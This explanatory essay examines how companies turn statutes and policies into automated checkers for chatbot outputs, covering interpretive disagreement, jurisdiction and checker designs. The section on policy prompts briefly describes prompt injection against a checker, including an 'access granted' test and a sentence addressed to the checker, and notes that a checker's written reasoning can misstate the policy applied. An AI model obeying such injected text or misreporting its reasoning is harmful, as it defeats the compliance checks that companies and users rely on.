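In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested two of these remedies: a fixed method of interpretation and a rewritten rule. They took 56 rules from the "constitution" that Anthropic published in 2023 to guide its Claude models and rephrased them as commands, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." The rules are company principles, and many are vaguer than a typical statute. They then drew 5,000 conversations at random from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and chatbots, and had a model judge whether the chatbot had complied with a rule.

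They measured disagreement by entropy. If *p* is the share of judges who find that a response complies, the entropy is

> −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

With five judges, a unanimous verdict has an entropy of 0. If four find compliance and one does not, the entropy is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 0.72. A three-to-two split gives 0.97. The maximum is 1, for an even split, which is possible only with an even number of judges. He and colleagues averaged the entropy over all the conversations.

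The first panel had five open models from 2024 and 2025: Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B. When they had no guidance on how to interpret the rules, at least one model dissented on more than half of the conversations tested for 20 of the 56 rules. For a few rules, such as the one requiring a response to show "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the share was above 85 percent. A company that used disagreement as a warning, and sent every split vote on such a rule to a person, would be sending most of its traffic. It would have to escalate only the close splits, or fix the rule first.

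**Using the same method.** He and colleagues then told all five models to use the same method of interpretation. They tested 12 methods, one narrow, one broad and ten adapted from the more specific maxims that American courts use, on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement and so had the most room for improvement. Entropy was highest or close to the highest for all five rules when no method was specified, so most methods helped, though how many did depended on the rule. Almost any method reduced disagreement about making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

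Allowing fewer methods can increase entropy, although the paper also argues that, in theory, it cannot. If nine of 12 methods lead to one verdict and three to the other, the entropy is 0.81, but keeping only three from each side raises it to 1. A company therefore has to test whether its chosen method helps.

**Rewriting the rule.** For the second remedy, one model, Qwen2.5-32B, acted as all the judges by applying each of the 12 methods in turn. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewrote the five rules these judges disagreed about most. In one version of the experiment, the smaller model was given three contested conversations and proposed ten new wordings per round for up to ten rounds, and the software kept the wording that produced the least disagreement. In the other, the researchers trained the smaller model with rewards for agreement among the judges and for staying close to the original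 text. Seven people then reviewed the rewrites for changes of meaning. The table shows shortened versions of the best rewrites that most reviewers thought had not substantially changed the meaning.

| Original rule | Rewritten rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
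| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

An average of 0.413 is equivalent to one of the 12 judges dissenting in every conversation, and 0.033 to one dissenting in about one conversation in 12. These are large improvements on conversations that the rewriting model had not seen. However, all 12 judges were the same model, Qwen, and a wording that makes Qwen agree with itself may not have the same effect on other models.

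The first three rewrites also suggest why it worked. Each turns a duty to do something into a ban on doing the opposite. A recipe for soup does nothing to oppose torture, so a literal reader could find that it breaks the original rule, while a reader who considers the rule's purpose would let it pass. Neither would have reason to object under the rewritten rule. But a response that describes slavery without condemning it could now comply too. He and colleagues discuss this change of meaning, although they swap the original and the rewrite. A company may accept such a change in its own policy, but if it makes the same change to a rule taken from a statute, the checker no longer enforces the statute.

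### Agreement on a wrong answer

He and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves consistency but doesn't guarantee that the result matches what the rulemaker intended. A rule that produces no disagreement is easy to write, whether or not it reflects that intent. For example, "Every message about money is an inducement" and "No message is an inducement" would both bring the entropy close to zero.

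Polling has the same weakness, because models learn from much the same text and can share a bias. All five models on the panel leaned towards broad readings. If they all read "inducement" too broadly, their unanimous vote would give no warning of the error, and the panel would be as consistently wrong as Claude Opus 4.6 was on the spacecraft cases. Agreement is therefore only weak evidence that an answer is right, though disagreement is a good reason to look at a case. To confirm an answer, someone has to check it against an outside authority, such as a court decision or a lawyer's judgement, and lawyers also disagree with each other.

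### Can a model tell what ordinary people mean?

American judges often interpret a legal term by asking how an ordinary speaker of English would understand it, and a few have put the question to a language model. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", Judge Kevin Newsom argued that models can usefully predict how ordinary people use words because they learn from such a wide range of writing. In a later case, on whether threatening people with a gun leaves them "physically restrained", he described the models more modestly, as a supplement to dictionaries. The legal scholars Hoffman and Arbel add that a model only has to be harder to misuse than the alternatives, including a judge's own intuition.

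Another argument for using models to interpret the law is that they may be more even-handed than judges. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) compared a GPT model with human judges on a dispute about an accident, varying which side deserved sympathy and whether the governing law was a rule or a standard. The model followed the law every time. The judges followed it less often, especially when it was a standard. However, the standard pointed to one correct answer, so the experiment measured willingness to follow clear law and didn't test the harder task of interpreting unclear law.

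*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim about ordinary meaning directly. The researchers used 138 hypothetical insurance disputes, based on real contracts, that 1,338 American native speakers of English had judged in an earlier study. In one, a policy covers damage to car "accessories", and the policyholder claims for a broken GPS navigation system. The researchers gave the disputes to GPT-4 and 14 open models in nine wordings, for example changing "yes or no" to "no or yes", or asking whether the person was *not* covered.

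Slight changes of this kind could reverse a model's conclusion. The models' answers correlated at best moderately with people's, and only for some models and some wordings. Current models may well do better, because GPT-4 is several generations old and the test relied on the probability of "yes" or "no" as the first word, which left no room for reasoning. Until someone repeats the test on newer models, a company has little basis for assuming that its checker interprets "inducement" as customers do.

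The sensitivity to wording also weakens Hoffman and Arbel's argument. If a small edit to the question changes the answer, an interested party can keep editing until the answer suits it. Purushothama and colleagues raise this risk for litigation, but it applies at least as much to a company that writes its checker's prompt in private and loses sales when the checker blocks a message. Purushothama and colleagues also question Newsom's premise, because a model may be repeating what dictionaries and online forums say about a word, which can differ from how people use it. Ordinary usage is also only a starting point for terms that a statute defines, such as "investment" in the British Act.

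### One answer where the law has several

A judge who consults a model still has to write an opinion that a higher court can overturn. A checker applies the model's reading at once, usually with no notice that another reading was available. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model returns one meaning for a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the debate through which people normally settle such terms. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" used ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of having people review each book.

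People and institutions also routinely settle on single meanings, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues see three differences when a model does so. First, a model is so cheap and convenient that one model's habits can determine the outcome of a huge number of cases. Second, people tend to treat a model's confident answer as final, where they might have argued with a colleague. Third, a court or agency follows a known procedure, gives reasons under its own name and usually allows an appeal, while a model's answer typically comes with none of these. The first and third differences are serious for a checker, which may apply one hidden reading of "inducement" or "incitement" to millions of messages.

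Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one meaning to be useful. A checker has to, because it must either allow or block each message. But the company can still record that the case was doubtful. If three models voted to block and two to allow, the company can log the split and each model's reasons along with the decision, and give the user a way to object.

### Who is making the law?

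A company that turns "inducement" into a precise list decides what the word means for everyone who uses its chatbot. Critics object that this is lawmaking by unelected people. Escher and colleagues warn that when developers alter a law in translating it, the change escapes democratic oversight. In the speed-limit experiment, seemingly minor coding choices had such large effects that the researchers wanted someone with rule-making authority to make them. By picking one reading, a company can also end a political compromise on its own. He and colleagues note that legislators may support an openly worded bill because each expects a different reading to prevail.

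The usual answer is that nobody can enforce a rule without interpreting it. Police officers, for example, decide how far over the speed limit a driver may go. The same is true in baseball, where the rulebook defines the strike zone, the area a pitch must pass through to count as a strike, by the plate and the batter's body. Major League Baseball spent seven years working out how to automate the call, and the system it introduced in 2025 enforced a different zone from the one in the rulebook. Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Baseball*, found that the zone in practice had always been a mixture of the written definition and umpires' decisions. They argue that people should treat the enforcement technology as the rule itself and judge it by how it works for the people subject to it.

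On that view, a company cannot avoid interpreting the provision, and it should publish its interpretation. The speed-limit researchers recommended open code and a body to set standards for automated enforcement. Regulators, competitors and users could then see, for example, that a chatbot treats every mention of past returns as an inducement, and argue that it shouldn't. Morse (2019), in *Government-to-Robot Enforcement*, goes further and sees possible benefits in governments dealing directly with the makers of compliance software, so that the two might together settle what the law requires. Tax software already works somewhat like this. The law professor Harry Surden observed at the 2013 conference that TurboTax contains many judgement calls that the American tax authority accepts more or less without question.

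This answers the charge of secrecy better than the charge of usurping authority. A police officer can let one driver off and ticket the next, but software applies a tolerance fixed in advance for everyone. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) points out that legislators wrote many laws on the assumption that enforcement would be lenient and patchy, and it calls for keeping human discretion somewhere in any automated system. A company also can't always get an authoritative reading beforehand, because some courts, such as Australia's, may rule only on a live dispute. If a company reads a ban too loosely, a regulator or customer may eventually take it to court. An overly strict reading probably won't be challenged that way, because users rarely sue over an answer they never received, so the mistake can last for years unless users have an easy way to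 complain. At the same conference, Surden cited the automatic removal of lawful videos from YouTube to argue that an appeal should be as easy to make as a takedown.

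## Deciding which country's law applies

After a company works out what a provision means, it still has to determine where the provision applies. A chatbot can serve users in dozens of countries, and one answer can fall under the laws of several of them.

The user's location often decides which country's law applies. For example, an American retailer whose chatbot promotes shares to a customer in Leeds could break section 21 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*. Where the provider does business can matter too. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) found that French data protection law covered Google's search engine, although Google is an American company, because a subsidiary promoted and sold advertising space in France.

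The law may also protect someone who is neither the user nor the provider. The EU's "right to be forgotten" lets people demand that a search engine remove certain links from results for their name. The right belongs to the person named, whoever is searching. If a user in Toronto asks a chatbot about a woman in Lyon, the answer may therefore raise a question about her rights under EU law.

A checker can't read most of this from the output. The company knows where it has subsidiaries. Like Google, it can estimate a user's location from the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), but the estimate fails if the user connects through a server in another country. The company often doesn't know where the woman in the answer lives.

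### Extra duties, different thresholds and real conflicts

When two countries' laws apply, a company may be able to easily comply with both because one law only adds a duty. For example, the EU requires a notice that a chatbot is AI, and a company can show that notice in a country that doesn't require it without breaking any law there.

Laws can also set different thresholds for the same thing. *RegDivergence-101* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from the clinical trial guidance of the American and European drug regulators, the FDA and the EMA. For gene therapies, the FDA recommends following patients for 15 years, while the EMA leaves the period to a case-by-case assessment of risk. A chatbot drafting trial plans could propose 15 years and probably satisfy both. For ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, the FDA refers to a "modified Mayo score" of 5 to 9 and the EMA to a "full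 Mayo score" of 9 to 12. These are different measures of severity, so neither range is simply stricter.

In the worst case, nobody can obey both laws. Suppose an Austrian court orders a platform to remove an insult to a politician worldwide, and another country forbids platforms to remove political posts. In that second country, the platform must break one of the two laws or stop operating. Bans on content rarely conflict this way, because a chatbot can obey both countries' bans by leaving a sentence out. A conflict arises only when one law requires what another forbids and at least one of them applies beyond its own country's borders.

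### How far a removal order reaches

The CJEU ruled on that reach twice in the autumn of 2019. The first case began in May 2015, when France's data protection authority, the CNIL, told Google to remove links from every version of its search engine whenever it granted a right-to-be-forgotten request. Google removed them only from its versions for EU countries. It later offered to hide them from anyone with an IP address in the requester's country of residence, whichever version they used. According to the CJEU's judgment, the CNIL found this insufficient and fined Google €100,000 in March 2016.

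Google won on the main point. According to the CJEU's press release of 24 September 2019, a search engine must remove the links from its versions for all EU countries, but not worldwide. It must also discourage people in the EU from reaching the links through non-EU versions. IPPT's *Google is not required to carry out worldwide de-referencing of its search* (2019) summarises the reasons: many countries outside the EU don't recognise a right to de-referencing, and the balance between privacy and freedom of information probably varies a great deal between countries.

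Nine days later, the court appeared to reach the opposite result. Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician, had sued Facebook over a user's defamatory comments about her. Facebook had blocked the comments only for users in Austria, according to *Countries can order Facebook to take down content and restrict worldwide access*, by the law firm Simonsen Vogt Wiig. The CJEU held that EU law does not prevent a national court from ordering worldwide removal, as long as the order respects international law.

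The law firm Reed Smith's *Monitoring online content* (2019) reports criticism that the Facebook ruling may let EU countries with censorious laws set speech standards for the whole world, and that it seems to contradict the Google decision. The blog post *Monitoring duties of platform operators* (2019) replies that the two decisions are not necessarily inconsistent. This seems right, since the Google case concerned what EU law requires, whereas the Facebook case concerned what it allows a national court to order. Advocate General Szpunar advised the court in both cases, and in the Facebook case he again stressed that the public interest in access to information varies from place to place.

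The Facebook ruling also limits what a court order can require of software. An order can cover later posts with "equivalent" content, but, as EUbusiness reports, only if the differences in wording don't force the platform to make an independent assessment. A program that searches for near-copies meets that condition, but an order could not require a platform to have a language model decide whether a new, differently worded attack is also defamatory.

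Both cases concerned other people's words, which Google linked to and Facebook hosted, so neither settles what a company must do about a sentence its own model wrote. But they suggest that a checker needs two settings, one that limits a rule to a region and one that applies a particular order everywhere.

### What each policy costs

A company with users in many countries can apply the strictest rule to everyone. It then doesn't need to locate users, but this approach blocks the most lawful speech. Countries differ widely on hate speech, for example, so a single rule would hold every user to the limits of the most restrictive country. Critics of the Facebook ruling feared that courts would impose this result, and here the company would adopt it voluntarily.

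Following only the strictest rule can also leave an organisation non-compliant. Etemad (2026) proposes *SCITUS*, a framework for complying with Canada's federal and provincial AI rules, and warns that organisations which meet only the strictest requirements may miss duties specific to one jurisdiction. Sometimes there is no strictest rule, as with the two Mayo scores. The policy also saves less work than it seems to, because someone has to read every country's law to find the strictest, and check again whenever one changes.

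Separate rules for each region block less, since a user in Leeds gets only the British rule and a user in Lyon only the French one. But the company has to write, test and update a set of rules for each region, and it has to locate users correctly. If it gets a location wrong, it may deny a traveller lawful answers or give unlawful ones to someone with a disguised connection. Etemad reports that organisations which assess each Canadian jurisdiction separately need 12 to 16 weeks and end up with three to five unconnected sets of documents. Those assessments cover whole AI systems rather than output checks, and Etemad, whose company is called Scitus Solutions, has an interest in making separate assessments look burdensome.

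The company can ask the user, which works well for advice. If someone asks how to contest a dismissal, a chatbot that first asks "Where do you work?" avoids a serious mistake without blocking anything. Asking works badly for prohibitions, because a user who wants a forbidden output can name a permissive country. The company also learns nothing from the answer about the provider's subsidiaries or the woman in Lyon. Each question is also a small annoyance, especially for newcomers who don't yet know the local terms.

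A company can best handle a real conflict between countries' laws, or an order that claims to apply worldwide, by referring it to a lawyer. It would refer each type of conflict once and turn the answer into a rule. Until the answer arrives, it has to either block the whole category, including lawful outputs, or accept the risk. Most companies will probably need a mixture of methods: one notice for all users, regional rules for banned content, questions to the user before the model gives legal advice, and a lawyer for worldwide orders.

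### Language as a substitute for location

Software can detect a message's language instantly and with little computation, which makes language a convenient way to guess which country's law applies. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) paired language with law in *BabelSafe*, a test set for guard models. They collected 17 regulatory sources from 13 jurisdictions and had GPT-5 extract safety rules from each in its original language. They then generated about 51,000 requests and answers that comply with those rules or break them.

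Each language is matched to one country, except French, which has separate versions for France and Canada. English is matched to the United States, Spanish to Spain, and Portuguese to Brazil. A checker that chose its rules this way would apply American policy to the customer in Leeds and the EU's AI Act to a Spanish speaker in Mexico City. Some of the sources were not binding law. The American sources include a voluntary risk framework, and the Brazilian and Turkish sources are drafts. The Canadian source is the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that died in January 2025, according to Etemad.

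To test whether the extraction was stable, Zhao and colleagues repeated it five times for five of the languages. Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.7-Plus, compared the results with the originally extracted rules and agreed that 98.6 percent had kept their meaning. This shows that GPT-5 extracts rules consistently, but it could be repeating the same mistakes. Legal professionals provided better evidence of accuracy by comparing ten extracted samples in each language with the source text, which they rated 4.4 out of 5 on average. Neither check compares one language with another. In the published rules, the AI Act, the only source for Spanish, Dutch and Italian, became 40 rules in Spanish, 41 in Dutch and 45 in Italian. The Italian list may just split the same duties into more rules, but a company that relied on these lists would enforce a different version of the same law in each language.

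The labels are less certain than the rules. Five models labelled each request or answer as breaking its rule or not, and Zhao and colleagues kept only the items to which at least four gave the same label. They then asked speakers of the language, who were not required to have legal training, to judge samples. Individual judgements matched the labels 81.6 percent of the time overall, but only 72.6 percent of the time for answers, which are what output constraints apply to. Zhao and colleagues had deliberately made the answers borderline.

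They also used the data to train a guard model, BabelGuard, in two sizes. The larger one caught 99 percent of the simplest forbidden requests but only 49 percent of the forbidden answers, with almost no false alarms. Its F1 of 0.66 on answers was still the best among the 13 guard models and moderation tools tested, followed by OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B with 0.61. Both models received the relevant rule with each item, so neither had to work out which country's rule applied. Zhao and colleagues say the benchmark measures consistency with a stated policy and does not establish whether a real system meets its legal obligations.

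A separate audit, *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026), tested which country's system models assume when a prompt doesn't mention a place. Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts in English and Mandarin Chinese on matters such as unemployment insurance and minimum wages, and gave them to seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat, under three sets of instructions. A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 responses and recorded which country's system each one assumed.

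When instructed to give a single answer, the models assumed the American legal system in 74.5 percent of responses to English prompts and China's in 53.3 percent of responses to Chinese prompts. All seven models showed this tendency, whichever country they came from. Without added instructions, the models were more careful in English. Those from American developers assumed the American system in 29 percent of their responses and mostly compared countries or kept to general principles. A checker has to return one verdict, so it is closer to the single-answer condition than to the one without added instructions.

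The audit is good evidence against choosing rules by language. A Mandarin speaker who works in California needs Californian labour law, but these models would often supply China's. Wang and Suresh recommend that models ask for the user's location or state at the start which country an answer covers. They tested only two languages, with prompts much shorter than most real questions. They also studied answers to users, and did not measure how often a model that checks outputs applies the wrong country's rule.

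### Can models keep different countries' laws apart?

Even with the right countries named, a model might attribute one country's rule to another. *CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 6,149 multiple-choice questions on contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law in China, California and Germany. In one question, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's approval, in California the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a legal representative's consent, before or after the purchase.

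In the easiest task, the model answers for one named jurisdiction. In the hardest, it receives a pool of possible conclusions and must match the right one to each of the three jurisdictions. Yang and colleagues also scored the legal sources the models cited by calculating F1 against a reference list.

| Model | One named jurisdiction | All three matched correctly | F1 for citations when matching |
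|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 86.9% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 71.8% | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 43.7% | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 40.5% | 0.24 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models know the rules but confuse which legal system each belongs to. For GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the problem may instead be trouble with the answer format. Judging from its scores for the separate jurisdictions, GPT-5.6 seems to have got all three wrong in roughly four items out of ten. That would be strange for a model that almost never errs when asked about one jurisdiction at a time, since a model that merely swapped China and Germany would still get California right. The near-perfect scores in the first column also deserve somewhat less weight, because Yang and colleagues kept only questions on which three earlier models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had agreed.

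A checker should test an output against one country's law at a time, and ordinary software should combine the results. Because the citations are weak, a person should confirm the source of each rule before it goes into the checker. CrossLex always names the jurisdictions, so it doesn't test whether a model can decide which law applies. Its questions are also about the outcome of disputes, such as whether a contract is valid, rather than what a chatbot may say.

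Before a company can choose between one rule and several, it has to find out where the laws differ. Wu and colleagues tested whether a model can help find these differences. Their 101 pairs of FDA and EMA requirements each have one of three labels: the agencies agree (42 pairs), they diverge (38), or only one regulates the point (21). The simplest method scored best. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, read both texts with definitions of the labels and reached a macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores for the three labels) of 0.830. Because there are so few pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 0.75 to 0.91.

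A more elaborate method did worse, with 0.663. The same model first reduced each requirement to a structured summary of who must do what and how strong the duty is, and then compared the summaries. It missed the difference in the gene-therapy guidance because both summaries contained "recommended" and the comparison didn't take the 15 years into account. A company that compares extracted rules instead of the original provisions could make the same mistake.

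The label "diverge" covers both different thresholds and incompatible requirements, so a company could not tell from even a perfect score whether one strict rule would satisfy both agencies. The two annotators work on AI products for the drug industry and have no formal credentials in regulatory affairs, although most of the pairs come from published comparisons by experts. Most importantly, someone had already matched each FDA requirement with its EMA counterpart. A company starting from the two agencies' full guidance would have to find the pairs itself, and it could call an agency silent only after searching everything the agency had published.

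## Enforcing the rule by prompt, trained classifier or program

Once a company knows what a provision means and where it applies, it has to turn the rule into a check that can run on every message. The Manchester retailer could do this for section 21 in four ways. It could use a policy prompt, giving a language model the text of the rule with each message and asking whether the message breaks the rule. It could train a guard model to tell lawful messages from unlawful ones, using thousands of examples labelled by people. It could write a compiled rule, which is a program that, for example, blocks any message naming a company's shares unless the retailer's records show that it is authorised. Or it could build a hybrid checker, which asks a model a few narrow questions, such as "Does this message urge the reader to buy?", and uses a program to combine the answers with the retailer's records.

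| Design | To change the rule | What anyone can prove about it | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy prompt | Edit the text | Nothing, only measure its accuracy | Verdicts vary with wording and between runs |
| Trained guard model | Label new examples and retrain | Nothing, only measure its accuracy | Misjudges cases unlike its examples |
| Compiled rule | Translate and review again | That it applies the encoded rule to the facts supplied | Repeats a mistranslation every time |
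| Hybrid checker | Change a question or the code, then retest | The same, but only for the logic | One wrong answer from the model leads to a wrong verdict |

### Policy prompts and trained guard models

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two freely downloadable models built to check content against a policy given in the prompt. Each returns a verdict with written reasoning. When Parliament added claims management to section 21, a retailer with this kind of checker could have added a sentence to its policy and applied the new rule to the next message.

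A traditional guard model infers a boundary from labelled examples without being given the rule, so the retailer would have had to collect and label messages about compensation claims and then retrain the model. Such a classifier is fast and cheap to run, and OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. But few statutes have tens of thousands of decided cases, so most of the labels would have to come from the company's own staff or from another model.

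OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports how accurately models judge content under several policies at once. The larger model got every label right for 46.3 percent of items, the smaller one for 43.6 percent and GPT-5 for 43.2 percent. This measure is harsh, since a model that judged each of seven policies correctly 90 percent of the time, with unrelated errors, would get all seven right only 48 percent of the time. Still, a company that puts all its rules into one prompt should expect many of the results to contain at least one mistake.

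The written reasoning helps a reviewer find mistakes, but it is weak evidence that the model applied the rule. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model received. A policy prompt also leaves the checker open to manipulation, because the model reads the rule and the text it is checking together. In one test, a user tried to make the model say "access granted" against its instructions. The larger model resisted 73 percent of the time and the smaller one 51 percent. OpenAI gives this result less weight because the models are not meant for chatting with users. However, a customer could try to manipulate the checker indirectly, by asking a shopping chatbot to include a sentence addressed to the checker in its answer.

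Reasoning about every message is expensive. OpenAI uses a similar internal model, and in some launches safety reasoning took as much as 16 percent of all computing power. To save money, OpenAI uses small classifiers to pick out content on sensitive subjects such as biology, and sends only that content to the reasoning model. Sometimes the check runs while the user is already reading, which is too late for section 21.

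OpenAI also publishes ready-made prompts, so a company doesn't have to write every policy from scratch. The prompts cover subjects such as graphic violence and age-restricted goods, but they are safety standards, not statutes.

### Code-as-Auditor: turning a statute into questions

The two remaining designs break the rule into parts before any case arrives. *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) presents a hybrid checker for privacy and AI laws in which GPT-5 translates each provision into code with three parts. The condition of application determines whether the provision covers the case. The condition of compliance states what must be true for the case to comply. The effect changes how other provisions apply, which lets the code handle exceptions. For example, Article 15(3) of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act makes an exception to the consent requirement in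 Article 15(1), so its effect can lift that requirement.

Article 26(2) of the same Act deals with outsourcing. In this format it comes out roughly as follows:

> Applies if: the organisation controls personal data AND outsources its processing
>
> Complied with if: it discloses who the contractors are AND people can look this up at any time

A program then works through the provisions. If a provision doesn't apply, the program skips it and its sub-provisions. If it does apply, the program carries out its effect, runs its sub-provisions and tests its condition of compliance. If that condition isn't met, the provision counts as violated.

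**Generating and verifying the code.** After GPT-5 drafts the code for a provision, a second model call scores it from 0 to 5 on each of five criteria: whether every new question is necessary, whether each has a yes-or-no answer, whether the code follows the structure of the law, whether it captures the provision's logic and exceptions, and whether it would run. The second call also suggests fixes, and GPT-5 revises the code. This can repeat for up to ten rounds, and the software then keeps the highest-scoring version.

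When Kim and colleagues removed this loop, the code would not run at all. But raising the number of rounds to 14 lowered F1 by 12.7 points out of 100 on the GDPR and by 16.3 on the Korean law, which put the method behind its best rival on both. Because the software always keeps the version that the verifier scored highest, the verifier had apparently given higher scores to code that did worse on real cases. Kim and colleagues chose the limit of ten after seeing how the number of rounds affected these results, so their headline scores probably overstate how well the method works. They also say that the loop shows only that the code is a well-formed procedure, not that it preserves the meaning of the statute.

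**Person, act, time and place.** The code cannot tell from a description of events whether people could look up the contractors "at any time", so a smaller model answers that question. To help it, Kim and colleagues split each question into four. They follow the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen, who held that a legal norm is valid for certain persons, acts, times and places. A model rewrites the four questions with the names and dates of the case, and each answer is true, false or, if the record doesn't contain the answer, "none".

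In one Korean case, an agency passed 170 million facial images to 24 companies in June 2020. It published the details of the outsourcing on its website on 20 October 2021. A language model that reasoned freely about the case concluded that the agency had complied because it had disclosed the details and people could easily check them, but the four questions led to a different result.

| Dimension | Question | Answer |
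|---|---|---|
| Person | Is the agency a data controller? | Yes |
| Act | Did it disclose the details of the outsourcing? | Yes |
| Time | Did it disclose them in June 2020? | No |
| Place | No limit in the provision | Not needed |

The program requires every answer to be favourable, and at least one wasn't, so it reported a violation. For 16 months, nobody could have looked up who had the images. The model that reasoned freely was given both dates but didn't consider the gap between them, whereas the question about time required comparing them. That question also relies on a legal judgement that the duty to disclose began on the day the outsourcing did. If the drafting model had interpreted "at any time" differently, it would have produced a different question.

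Facts missing from the record count in favour of the accused, as they would in a court that puts the burden of proof on the accuser. This default suits rulings on past conduct but can be dangerous when checking outputs. If nobody supplied the retailer's authorisation status, a checker that used it would allow the share promotion. A reviewer can at least use the list of "none" answers to see which facts are missing.

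Kim and colleagues tested the method on three laws. The test cases for the two European laws came from an existing collection of court cases, privacy policies and invented scenarios. Those for the Korean law were GPT-5 summaries of 406 published decisions by the country's data protection commission. The checker had to identify which articles had been violated.

| Law | F1, Code-as-Auditor | F1, best rival method | F1, direct prompt |
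|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 0.907 | 0.876 | 0.460 |
| GDPR | 0.612 | 0.578 | 0.435 |
| Korean privacy law | 0.553 | 0.430 | 0.294 |

The gains over the best competing method are 3.1, 3.4 and 12.3 points, and the largest is on the law with the most cross-references per article. The score of 0.553 is still low. Combined with the recall of 0.80 on the Korean cases, it implies a precision of about 0.42, so more than half of the violations the checker reported were not among those the commission had found.

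On two other tasks the gains were much smaller. Code-as-Auditor was 92.0 percent accurate on American telemarketing rules, compared with 90.7 percent for GPT-5, and 82.7 percent accurate on federal tax law, compared with 81.3 percent for GPT-5 mini. These differences are no larger than the variation between runs. The gains were probably smaller because these comparisons included large models answering directly, whereas on the three privacy and AI laws every method used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, to judge the cases. Without help, Qwen scored only 44.6 and 40.3 percent on the telemarketing and tax tasks. The method therefore seems most useful for getting a large model's accuracy from a small one.

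### Which rules benefit from logic

A comparison by IBM researchers suggests which kinds of rule repay this effort. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, had Claude Opus 4.7 translate four sets of rules into formal logic. For each case, a second model filled in a form with the relevant facts, without seeing the rules, and a solver worked out the result. They compared this with giving the model the full rules in a prompt. These are the accuracies with GPT-OSS-120B as the second model:

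| Task | Policy prompt | Facts plus logic |
|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Salary rules for basketball trades | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Income tax | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Workplace conduct | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The hybrid was also much steadier on baggage fees when Nair and colleagues reworded the questions, for example by adding distractions or a frustrated tone. Its accuracy on the reworded questions was 0.98, while the policy prompt's accuracy fell to 0.27. The hybrid also used about a tenth as many tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes), because the model no longer had to read the whole policy each time. The prompted models' replies on baggage fees averaged only 63 tokens, which left little room to work out the sums. A newer model that reasons at length might close much of the gap.

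The workplace rules gained almost nothing. A rule such as "Do not work under the influence of drugs or alcohol" involves little logic, and the hard part is judging whether it applies to the situation. Many bans on what a chatbot may say are more like this rule than like a table of baggage fees. For section 21, a program can reliably combine the answers about business, authorisation and approval, but it can't make the question about inducement easier to answer.

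The tax result shows the typical weakness of compiled rules. With the logic, all four models scored 0.31, though they ranged from 8 billion to about 120 billion parameters. If the models had been misreading the facts, the larger ones would probably have done better. The identical scores suggest that the translation lacked some of the tax rules, and Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of their translations.

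### Combining a model's judgements

In most hybrid checkers, someone has to decide which questions go to the model and which to the program. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) automates this decision. One of its policies requires a customer-service agent to pass a conversation to a person once the customer has raised the same unresolved problem three times. A small model can judge whether two messages describe the same problem, and ordinary code can count the repeats. Claude Opus 4.8 writes a first version of the program, tests it, and revises the code and the questions for the small model for up to eight rounds. Between rounds, it creates cases on which the program might depart from the policy. When the policy changes, the company has to repeat this process or edit the program by hand.

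Mazza and Levi tested four tasks with GPT-5.4 nano, a small, cheap model, answering the questions. Accuracy was between 0.38 and 0.60 with a direct prompt and between 0.78 and 0.87 with the programs. The programs were also more consistent than large models. On a task of choosing the dashboard panels a user had in mind, two open models running a SCOPE program changed their answers at least once in five runs on 5 to 7 percent of cases. Working from the policy alone, GPT-5.5 did so on 37 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 26 percent.

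Greater consistency did not always bring greater accuracy. On a task auditing an automated critic, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the two more consistent models, was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for GPT-5.5. Opus labels the invented cases, so the program also inherits any mistake Opus makes in interpreting the policy. All four policies were product rules of the kind companies write for themselves, not laws.

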